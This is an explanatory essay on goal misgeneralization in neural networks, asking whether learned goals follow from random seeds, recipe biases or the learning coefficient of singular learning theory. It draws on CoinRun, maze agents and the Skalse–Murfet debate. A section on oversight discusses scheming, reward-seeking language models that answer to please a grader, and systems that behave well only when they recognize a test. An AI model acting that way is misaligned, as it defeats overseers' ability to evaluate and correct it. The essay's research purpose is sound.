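# Whether the goals neural networks learn are arbitrary or systematically biased when training loss does not decide

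## What training settles and what it leaves open

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers never intended, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. It can happen because training data rarely fit only one goal. Two goals may lead to the same action on every training example but to different actions later, so the training score can't be used to predict which one the system will learn. Researchers disagree about what does determine this. The answer affects whether anyone can predict what a system will pursue before it reaches a situation where the difference matters.

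### Weights, loss and seed

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds another list of weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The number of layers, their width and how they connect make up the architecture. One architecture can compute a huge number of different functions, depending on its weights, and training is a search for weights that make the network perform its task.

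The search needs a measure of failure. Training loss is a number that says how badly the network does on its training examples: for a language model, how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. Write w for the list of all weights and L(w) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way:

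w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η sets the size of the step. An optimizer is any rule of this family. The common ones estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, and some also rescale the step for each weight separately. In reinforcement learning the network serves as a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, and the developer scores the actions with a numerical reward. High reward then plays the part of low loss.

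Chance enters a training run mainly through the initial weights and the order of the examples. A random number generator produces both, and a single number, the seed, determines its output. The developer chooses everything else, which makes up the recipe: the data, the input encoding (the form in which inputs reach the network, such as raw pixels or coordinates), the architecture, and the optimizer and its settings. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at different weights, though often at about the same loss.

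Developers draw training inputs from a source called the training distribution. Inputs that this source almost never produces are off-distribution. Developers usually check a network on examples they held back from training, but those examples come from the same source. Levine (2026) concludes in *Math for AI Safety* that such a test cannot distinguish between two internal mechanisms that agree on the training distribution but disagree off-distribution.

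### The coin game

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a platform game. A program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing moves. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened under several different seeds.

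The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But when the coin is always at the right, an agent with the proxy goal "go right" earns the same reward as one with the intended goal "get the coin". A level with the coin elsewhere is a probe input, meaning an off-distribution input on which the two goals lead to different actions.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows two kinds of off-distribution failure in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order in a simulated 3D world, and had learned to do so by following an expert companion. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed that companion, even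 though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating and would have scored about zero by standing still. The second kind of failure worries safety researchers more because a competent system with the wrong goal can do worse than a broken one.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test. But developers can add such data only if they have thought of the distinction beforehand, and a few telling examples may not be enough. In a small grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by eating apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Its training had contained evidence against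 doing this, since only apples earned reward, but overvaluing shields reduced its reward too little in 25 steps to matter.

### Telling which goal an agent learned

The obvious way to find out which goal an agent learned is to run it on probe inputs and count how often it reaches the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, repeated the training on 100,000 levels and found that the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a blind program that cycled through "right", "jump right" and "down right" got it in 55.50%. An agent can easily hit a coin on its path by accident, and the remaining difference may only mean that the trained agent died or got stuck less often. A low score on the intended goal is also ambiguous, because the agent may just be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores agents on the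 proxy goal, using levels where the two goals call for different behavior. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the proxy suggest a competent agent with the wrong goal.

Even then, several descriptions of the goal may fit the agent's behavior. The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favors "go right". Their training method also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest just in front of the wall. So the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall" while the agent's actions fitted "go right", even though the critic and the component that chose the actions were trained together.

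For this reason "learned goal" means here the outcome that best explains and predicts a system's choices, off-distribution inputs included. The definition that Shah and colleagues give likewise requires neither an inner representation of the goal nor a desire for it. It borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Such talk can be made exact. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path τ through the environment. One is that an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, the other that a "device" d did, a fixed rule with no aim:

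p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the weight given beforehand to each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and yet, on average, the first number exceeds the second. In a small grid world, a path that led straight to the goal's old position came out as an agent's with probability 0.9999. A path from a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere came out at 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything large, so in practice researchers fall back on probe inputs.

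Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether describing agents as having goals helps predict their behavior. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and color in a maze, most of them on one object first and then on another. No training maze offered a choice between objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent's choices are coherent, one score per object should reproduce them, with the probability of choosing A over B given by σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time, although the training objective did not require such coherence. Each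 agent was trained from only one seed, so the result shows that learned goals can be coherent, but not that a second run would produce the same goals.

An agent that runs past a coin may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and a wrong belief about where the coin is. Levine cites a known result that, without further assumptions, the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and world models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on what its past behavior implies about its behavior in new environments. A claim about which goal a system has learned is therefore a working hypothesis, and the system's behavior on a new input can overturn it.

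### The puzzle

The coin game is an example of a more general problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution available for training. They prove a result about environments that are ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it outside those distributions. If a training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, it may output one that pursues the second goal there.

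One of their examples is harder to fix than the coin game. A developer trains a network to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as labels, all of which are right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit this data equally well. They differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer cannot supply correct labels for those.

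The lemma proves that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method does not favor some optimal agents over others, which is the point in dispute. Both sides can accept that the loss leaves a lot of room for such a bias. Levine notes that large networks can reach zero training error on labels that are pure noise, and that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. Fitting the training data therefore does little to constrain what a large network does on other inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical term "underspecification" for this. Many settings of the weights satisfy the loss equally well, and some of them solve the problem in different ways and so generalize differently.

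If many settings of the weights have the same low loss but behave differently off-distribution, the loss can't explain why training finds one rather than another, which leaves three possible explanations.

When training loss does not decide which goal a network learns, chance might. Ten runs of one recipe with different random seeds would then produce some agents that go for the coin and some that go right, and nobody could predict which run would produce which. Another possibility is an inductive bias, a repeatable tendency of the recipe to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In that case the ten runs would mostly agree, and a different optimizer or input encoding might change all of them together. The last possibility is that the solutions differ in complexity, which can be measured on the training data even when their loss is equal. The leading measure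 is the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss is tightened. If training favored solutions with a smaller coefficient, a developer could forecast the outcome without any probe inputs.

The candidate explanations can also combine. A training recipe may favor one goal while the random seed leads an individual run to learn another. A preference for low complexity would also be a repeatable bias, though one that can be detected in the training data. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to both inductive bias and random effects, but don't say how much each contributes.

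### Why an overseer would want to know

Scheming means behaving well in training to gain influence that serves a different goal later. A schemer's training record can therefore look the same as that of a system with the intended goal.

Carlsmith's basic concern in *Scheming AIs* (2023) is that if performing well in training is a way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would motivate a model to perform well for that reason, which Carlsmith calls scheming. The goals that would lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. Carlsmith also sees reasons for comfort, including that scheming takes extra reasoning, which may reduce performance and so be selected against. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25% probability of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by the ordinary methods of the time.

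Testing for a model's goals is difficult whatever that number is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied a related proxy goal in language models, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. They note that a model with the intended goal and one that seeks reward can look identical while a grader is watching. A reward-seeker is not necessarily a schemer, since it may value the grader's approval for its own sake, but both are hard to test for the same reason. The coin agent could not tell test levels from training levels and adjust its behavior, but a system that can may behave as its testers hope on the inputs they designed to expose it.

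Whoever has to judge whether a system is safe to use would then want evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves in tests. Knowing how training selects among goals with equal training loss would provide such evidence. If the selection depends on the random seed, a good result from one run is weak evidence about the next run of the same recipe. If it depends on the recipe, developers might learn which goals the recipe favors from smaller systems that cannot yet recognize a test, provided the tendency persists as systems grow. If it depends on a complexity measured on the training data, developers could compare the candidate goals before deployment, so long as they can work out what weights would produce each goal.

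## What "arbitrary" and "systematically biased" mean

A learned goal can be arbitrary in three senses. It may depend on the random seed. The training recipe may fix it, but for reasons unrelated to what the developer wanted. Or it may depend on something that nobody can yet predict. A goal can be arbitrary in one sense but not in another.

In the simplest sense of "arbitrary", a result depends on the random seed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation on reliable machine learning, illustrates this with 100 models trained on random resamples of one dataset. All 100 make the same prediction about one person, but they split 50 to 50 about another, so the seed in effect decides the second person's result. The dissertation scores agreement on each case from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, about 20% of predictions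 scored 0.5.

A goal that every seed produces can still be arbitrary from the developer's point of view. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask what people mean when they complain that a hiring or lending algorithm treated them arbitrarily. On their analysis, the most plausible complaint is that the selection method serves the decision-maker's own aims badly across the cases it decides. People can hardly mean that the algorithm followed no rules, since an algorithm consists of rules. A method can serve the decision-maker's aims badly and still give the same answer every time. In machine learning, this can happen through what Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, call conventional choices, which developers make out of convenience or for lack of alternatives, without knowing their effect.

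Unpredictability is a separate property, because it depends on who is predicting. The recipe and the seed together determine the trained network almost completely. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, includes 24 retrainings with identical seeds, which could still differ because parallel processors add rounded numbers in varying order. But Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, cites a finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights makes two runs disagree as much as any two runs do, so no practical forecast could start from the seed. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, report that their agents pursued a mixture of goals and that the choice among them was often inexplicable.

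A better theory can reduce this kind of arbitrariness without changing the agents. Brown and Young built a method that predicts an agent's preferences in their mazes from its training history. It simulates how ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes, change as training rewards one object and then another. They fitted it only to agents trained on a single object, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two in sequence.

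Another maze experiment involves all three senses. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem, apparently preferring color to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, retrained such agents in a simpler maze and traced the preference to the input encoding. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one.

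Under most seeds, the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, agents from some seeds preferred the line and agents from others preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the red result was so consistent because the background textures are uneven across the three channels. If so, neither result is related to what the designer wanted, and only the green result depends much on the seed. The differences between agents are also partly predictable. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red line and a green one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

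### Noise and bias in bits

Information theory can put numbers on the difference between chance and bias. Let G be a trained system's behavior on a chosen set of probe inputs, sorted into categories such as "proxy goal" and "intended goal", and let R be the recipe. The entropy of G measures how uncertain it is:

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

where p(g) is the share of runs that fall in category g. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0.

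Seed noise is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the recipe, averaged over the recipes under comparison. Recipe bias is the mutual information between G and R, which is the amount of uncertainty that knowing the recipe removes:

H(G | R) = Σ p(r) H(G | R = r) and I(G; R) = H(G) − H(G | R).

Suppose that optimizer A produces the proxy goal in 95 of 100 seeds and optimizer B in 5 of 100, with everything else the same. If we pool the 200 runs, each goal appears 100 times, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. For either optimizer alone, the entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits are recipe bias, so most of the apparent randomness in the pooled runs comes from the choice of optimizer.

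These figures depend on the mix of recipes. If nine in ten developers used optimizer A, the proxy goal would appear in 86% of all runs, the pooled entropy would be 0.58 bits, and the recipe bias would drop to 0.30 bits, even though neither optimizer had changed.

G also has to describe the trained system, not a single trial. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits language models' errors into bias, meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance. But the repeated samples come from one fixed model, so the variance measures that model's inconsistency with itself. A model that takes the coin in half of its trials may do so under every seed, and its seed noise is then zero.

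Hidden bias, I(G; R | L, λ), is the information about the goal that the recipe still provides once training loss L and learning coefficient λ are known. If all 200 runs in the example had the same loss and coefficient, all 0.71 bits would be hidden. If every proxy-goal run had a lower coefficient than every intended-goal run, nothing would be hidden, because the coefficient alone would reveal the goal. The optimizer would still affect which goal a run learned, but an overseer could identify that goal from the training data.

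Loss and coefficient have to be rounded to a tolerance within which a developer would treat two runs as equally good. Otherwise, if A always ended at a loss of 0.0101 and B at 0.0102, the exact loss would identify the optimizer, and the formula would return a hidden bias of zero even if the optimizer affected the goal. Ganesh and colleagues build such tolerances into their definition of a set of interchangeable models. Conditioning can also raise the hidden bias above I(G; R), for example if a low coefficient goes with the proxy goal under A and with the intended goal under B.

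### Hard cases

The table gives the three quantities for several pairs of recipes, with equal numbers of runs from each.

| Proxy goal under A | Proxy goal under B | Pooled entropy H(G) | Seed noise H(G given R) | Recipe bias I(G; R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

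A recipe that produces the proxy goal in 90% of runs is both noisy and biased. If both recipes do this, the mutual information is zero, because it measures only how the recipes differ, not any preference they share. Measuring a shared preference requires a fixed baseline. Relative to an even split between two goals, the 90% recipe has a bias of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This figure depends on the chosen baseline. Unbiased training would not necessarily produce an even split, and dividing "proxy goal" into two finer categories would change the result.

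When every seed under both recipes leads to the proxy goal, seed noise is zero and the bias relative to an even split is one bit. The figures would be the same if every seed led to the intended goal, because entropy does not depend on which goal was intended, so the goal has to be reported alongside them. Consistency can also make a wrong goal worse. Creel and Hellman argue that isolated arbitrary decisions are usually of little moral concern, but that the same arbitrary rule applied by many employers can shut a person out everywhere. Similarly, if a recipe without seed noise produces a wrong goal, every system trained with it learns that goal.

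Two networks with different weights may compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its outputs. These differences don't add to the entropy of G, because G is defined on behavior. But G also misses any difference in behavior that the probes fail to expose. Suppose the coin agent learned to go right with some seeds and to reach the end wall with others. On levels where the wall is solid, all of these agents would act alike, and the measured noise would be zero. Similarly, Jordan found that the accuracy of image classifiers barely varied between seeds on the test distribution but varied significantly after a distribution shift.

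The average alone is a poor summary because it doesn't show how the runs are spread. Fifty runs that always take the coin and fifty that never do have the same average as a hundred runs that each take it half the time, but the first group has 1 bit of seed noise and the second has none. Runs can also spread evenly between the extremes. Entropy can distinguish an even spread from a few clusters if the categories are made finer. It stays near 1 bit for two tight clusters of equal size, whereas for an even spread it rises by another bit each time the number of categories doubles, until there are too few runs to fill them. This matters in practice because a few probes may be enough to tell which of two clusters a new run belongs to.

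### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on accidents early in training. It is easy to confuse with seed variance. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, for example, defines a path-independent process as one that reaches roughly the same outcome whatever the initialization or data order, which amounts to low seed variance. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* distinguishes how well a half-trained model predicts the final one from how well one run predicts another. The post leaves open how the two are related.

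How much the goal varies across seeds does not show whether it depends on what happens early in training. Suppose that late in training a new mechanism replaces everything the network learned earlier, and that the last few batches determine which mechanism it is. Runs with different seeds will then produce different results, though nothing early in training mattered. Or suppose that every run learns shape before color because the architecture makes shape easier, and that learning shape then keeps the network from ever learning color. All runs will then produce the same goal, but a developer who made color easier at the start might have got a different one.

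Watching ordinary runs can't reveal path dependence of the latter kind. If E is the state of the network early in training, the information that E adds about the goal, I(G; E | R), cannot exceed the seed noise H(G | R), which here is zero. Someone has to intervene. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, propose running pairs with the same seed and changing one thing for a short stretch of one run, such as the order of the data or the running averages that the optimizer keeps. Order matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step left behind. For two batches with gradients g_A and g_B, plain gradient descent on A and then B ends at a different point from B and then A, and for small steps the gap is about

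η²(∇g_B · g_A − ∇g_A · g_B),

where ∇g is the matrix that says how a gradient changes with the weights. One such gap is tiny, but later training may enlarge it or erase it.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much trained networks still depend on their initial weights. They varied the scale of those weights in image classifiers and averaged the results over ten seeds at each scale. With plain gradient descent on batches of 128 and a low learning rate, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though the networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training examples at every scale. The gap between scales was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, and it disappeared with a well-tuned version of gradient descent. Because the developer chooses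 the scale and averaging removes most of the effect of the seed, this is a difference between training recipes. It is also path dependence, since the final network depends on where it started.

The order of training stages is another part of the recipe that can cause path dependence. Brown and Young found that when two training objects shared a color or shape, reversing the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. But a version of their predictor that ignored the order did almost as well as the full one, so order accounted for only a small part of the variation.

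### How much of each

Researchers can compare noise and bias even when behavior does not fall into neat categories. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast stock volatility, using several optimizers that reached similar errors. They divided the average distance between the predictions of networks trained with different optimizers by the average distance between repeated runs with the same optimizer. A ratio of 1 would mean that switching optimizers changed the predictions no more than retraining did. For Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, the ratio was 2.08 in a simple feed-forward network and 1.13 in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. When they divided by the distance for the noisier optimizer instead of the average of the two, the transformer's 95% interval ran from 0.89 to 1.31, so switching optimizers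 may have changed its predictions no more than a rerun did.

These were predictions on ordinary held-out data, but the same calculation works for behavior on probe inputs. It gives separate measures of noise and bias for each recipe and set of probes, and both can be large. A claim that learned goals are arbitrary or biased must therefore specify the recipes and the probes.

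## What the learning coefficient measures and what it cannot tell apart

How much of a recipe's bias we can detect depends on how much we can infer about the learned goal from the learning coefficient. The coefficient, written λ, comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights make the same predictions.

### Counting nearly optimal weights

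A model with a single weight w between −1 and 1 and the loss w² has its lowest loss at w = 0. The weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The volume of nearly optimal weights therefore shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) as the tolerance ε decreases, and the exponent, 1/2, is the learning coefficient.

With two weights and the loss a² + b², the nearly optimal settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. In general, a bowl-shaped loss in d weights has λ = d/2. Levine contrasts this with the loss a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its best settings form a cross, and along each arm one weight can change freely. In the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the area within tolerance ε is

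4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent is 1/2, as if the model had only one weight, and the logarithm enlarges the area a little further. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 5.6% of the square is nearly optimal for a²b², against 0.008% for a² + b².

Watanabe proved that under fairly mild smoothness conditions the volume always follows a law of this form:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

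where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. It equals 1 for w² and 2 for a²b². A smaller λ means that nearly optimal weights are more plentiful at small tolerances. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put this in terms of information: halving an already small tolerance costs about λ more bits to specify the weights. They also define the local version, which counts only weights in a small ball around one solution w*.

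Neural networks have many flat directions. For example, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output. In the simplest case, some weights have no effect on the loss and each of the others adds a quadratic term. Then λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

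### Free energy

Volume matters because Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not search for one good setting of the weights. It starts with a prior φ(w), which gives every setting a probability before any data arrive, and multiplies each probability by how likely that setting made the data. After rescaling, the result is the posterior. The share of the posterior in some region of weights is proportional to

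Z_n = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over that region, n is the number of training examples and L_n(w) is the average loss on them. The free energy of the region is F_n = −log Z_n, so a low free energy means a large share. For a region around a solution w*, Watanabe's formula is

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The first term is the total loss on the training data, which grows in proportion to n. The second is the penalty for narrowing down the weights. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their probability. By the volume law, the remaining settings occupy a volume of order n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The third term corrects for the multiplicity and grows very slowly, since log log n is only 2.6 even at a million examples. The last term stays bounded as n grows and contains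 everything else, including the constant c and the prior's density near w*.

For a bowl-shaped loss, the second term is (d/2) log n, the classical penalty for having d parameters. In a neural network, λ replaces d/2 and is often much smaller. λ also controls how well a Bayesian learner predicts. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the learner's expected error on new examples from the training distribution is about λ/n.

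### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights w* and run gradient descent with random noise added to every step, plus a pull back toward w* that keeps the walk nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

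If the solution has many flat directions, the walk can move around without raising the loss much, and the estimate is small. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers and whose true values theorists have worked out. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The true values for ordinary networks are unknown, so researchers mostly compare estimates of λ between networks trained in similar ways. These estimates can distinguish solutions that have the same training loss. In an image classifier, the estimate fell when Lau and colleagues raised the learning rate, shrank the batches or increased the momentum (the part of each step that carries over from earlier ones), although the training loss reached zero in most of these runs.

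However, an estimate of λ is always made at some loss tolerance. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give the example of the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c. The second term dominates at losses well above c⁴, giving an exponent of 1/4, and the first dominates far below c⁴, giving 1/2. λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, so it is 1/2 here, but a learner with too few examples to resolve such small losses will behave as though it were 1/4.

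### Why off-distribution behavior drops out

The definition of λ limits what it can reveal about goals:

1. The loss near a solution determines λ there, as long as the prior is not zero at that solution.
2. That loss is an average over the training distribution.
3. What a network does on inputs that the training distribution never produces does not enter the average.
4. So nothing that happens only on such inputs can change λ.

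The first premise is a theorem and the other two hold by definition, so I see no way to resist the conclusion.

Suppose an agent learns the coin game by imitating expert play in levels where the coin is always on the right. To estimate its λ, a researcher perturbs the weights and measures how well the agent still imitates the expert in those levels. The measurement doesn't include what the agent would do if the coin were on the left. The estimate would also be the same whichever goal the developer had intended.

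An off-distribution input may still appear in training very rarely. If one level in a billion had the coin on the left, it would add a tiny term to the loss, like c²w² in the example above. That term can change λ in the limit of zero tolerance, but a learner trained on a million levels will almost certainly not have seen such a level.

A stricter loss still does not let the learning coefficient distinguish goals that produce the same behavior in training. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss", which compares a network's outputs with those of the original trained network instead of with the correct answers. This separates networks that reach the same average loss by making different mistakes. But it is still computed on the training inputs, where an agent that learned to move right and one that learned to reach the coin act identically.

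λ may still be correlated with the goal, because the same weights produce a network's behavior in training and off-distribution. An agent that goes for the coin needs a way to locate it, which an agent that only goes right can do without. The two mechanisms may constrain the weights to different degrees, and this can affect λ on the training levels even though both agents act the same there. Similarly, two programs can pass all the same tests and still differ in length.

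### Equal and unequal coefficients

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the free-energy formula to compare two solutions A and B. The logarithm of the posterior odds in favor of A is

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + smaller terms.

Their example is a network that judges whether strings of brackets are well formed. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an invalid order. A network can then classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. These are different mechanisms, and their learning coefficients need not be equal.

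If the losses are equal and the coefficients differ, the odds of A over B grow as n^(λ_B − λ_A). With a million examples, the odds are roughly a million to one for a difference of 1, a thousand to one for 0.5, and only four to one for 0.1. Wang and Murfet also point out that changing the training data changes the coefficients. A developer could therefore shift the odds by adding strings that both rules classify the same way, and Wang and Murfet went on to try this.

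"Equal loss" here must mean almost exactly equal. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes the log odds by 13.8, and a difference in loss of just 0.000014 per example is enough to cancel that. Finding that two networks' losses agree to three decimal places therefore does not establish that λ would decide between them.

The two goals may instead lie along one flat set, so that gradually changing the weights turns one goal into the other without affecting the training loss. If λ and m are the same all along the set, the terms that grow with n cancel. The prior and the lower-order terms then determine the odds, and more data from the same distribution will not shift them in the long run. Odds of two to one at a million examples would still be about two to one at a billion. If only the multiplicities differ, the odds grow as a power of log n, and a difference of 1 contributes a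 factor of about 14 at a million examples. A model with only two weights can produce either equal or unequal coefficients.

The bounded term can matter even where the coefficients differ. At a million examples, a difference of 13.8 in this term offsets a difference of 1 in λ, and a large network could easily have a bigger one. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post on the limits of the theory, warns that the approximation's error at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. It adds that the formula assumes exactly flat directions. If the architecture can only approximate the ideal solution, those directions may be slightly curved, and more data will not make them flat.

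### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Even where λ determines which solution is preferred, that solution might be the wrong one. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and on its parameter-function map, which matches each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Watanabe's theorem holds for almost any choice of the two, so on Skalse's view it can't explain why neural networks in particular prefer functions that generalize.

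Skalse illustrated this with a model that has 15 weights and computes polynomials up to x⁴. One coefficient is a single weight, another is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five. The only training point is (1, 1), which the functions 1, x² and x⁴ all fit. Skalse argued that x⁴ leaves more directions in which the weights can change without changing the function, so it has the lowest λ and the learner will prefer it, even though the constant is intuitively the best guess.

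The example needed two corrections. Skalse had first used the point (0, 0) and had assigned the weights in an order that favored the constant, as a commenter noticed. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote *Patterning* and *The Local Learning Coefficient*, replied that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ.

By the definition above, neither does. At x = 1 the model's output is the sum of its coefficients. Since one coefficient is a single weight, changing that weight alone always changes the output. The optimal weights therefore form one smooth surface with λ = 1/2 everywhere, including at the constant and at x⁴. With enough inputs to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2, for the same reason that a²b² has λ = 1/2, so every polynomial has λ = 5/2 and only the multiplicity differs. The example therefore belongs with the cases of equal learning coefficients,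 where the choice depends on the prior and the lower-order terms.

Skalse's general point survives, because Lau and colleagues built a cleaner example in their written reply. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as one that returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, λ is 1/2. If f₂ is the truth, λ is 1/16, because w⁸ stays tiny over much of the range: at w = 0.5 it is only 0.004. The lookup table is far more complex as a function, but this model can represent it with much less precision in its weight.

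Murfet accepted that such models exist, but answered that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights in a particular model. He said it was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected in a comment that λ does depend on the prior and the parameter-function map, as well as on the data distribution. His objection and Skalse's premise can both be true. The theorem holds for any map, so it is not enough by itself to predict which functions a neural network will favor, but the value of λ for a given network and dataset depends on that network's map.

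Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how models with more weights than they need can generalize well at all, and he thought singular learning theory came close to answering it. The second is why neural networks actually generalize well on natural data, and he agreed that the theory was far from answering it. At most, it reduced the question to why λ and a few related quantities are low for such networks. He also called Skalse's complaint about popular accounts of the theory fair, since he had met people who believed the theory had settled the second question.

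Skalse conceded in turn that this reduction was not trivial, that the polynomial example was pathological, and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. Commenters gave reasons to expect this correlation. The graph of a network built from the common ReLU function is made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so a graph with fewer bends has more flat directions. A network with four hidden units likewise has extra flat directions if three units would be enough.

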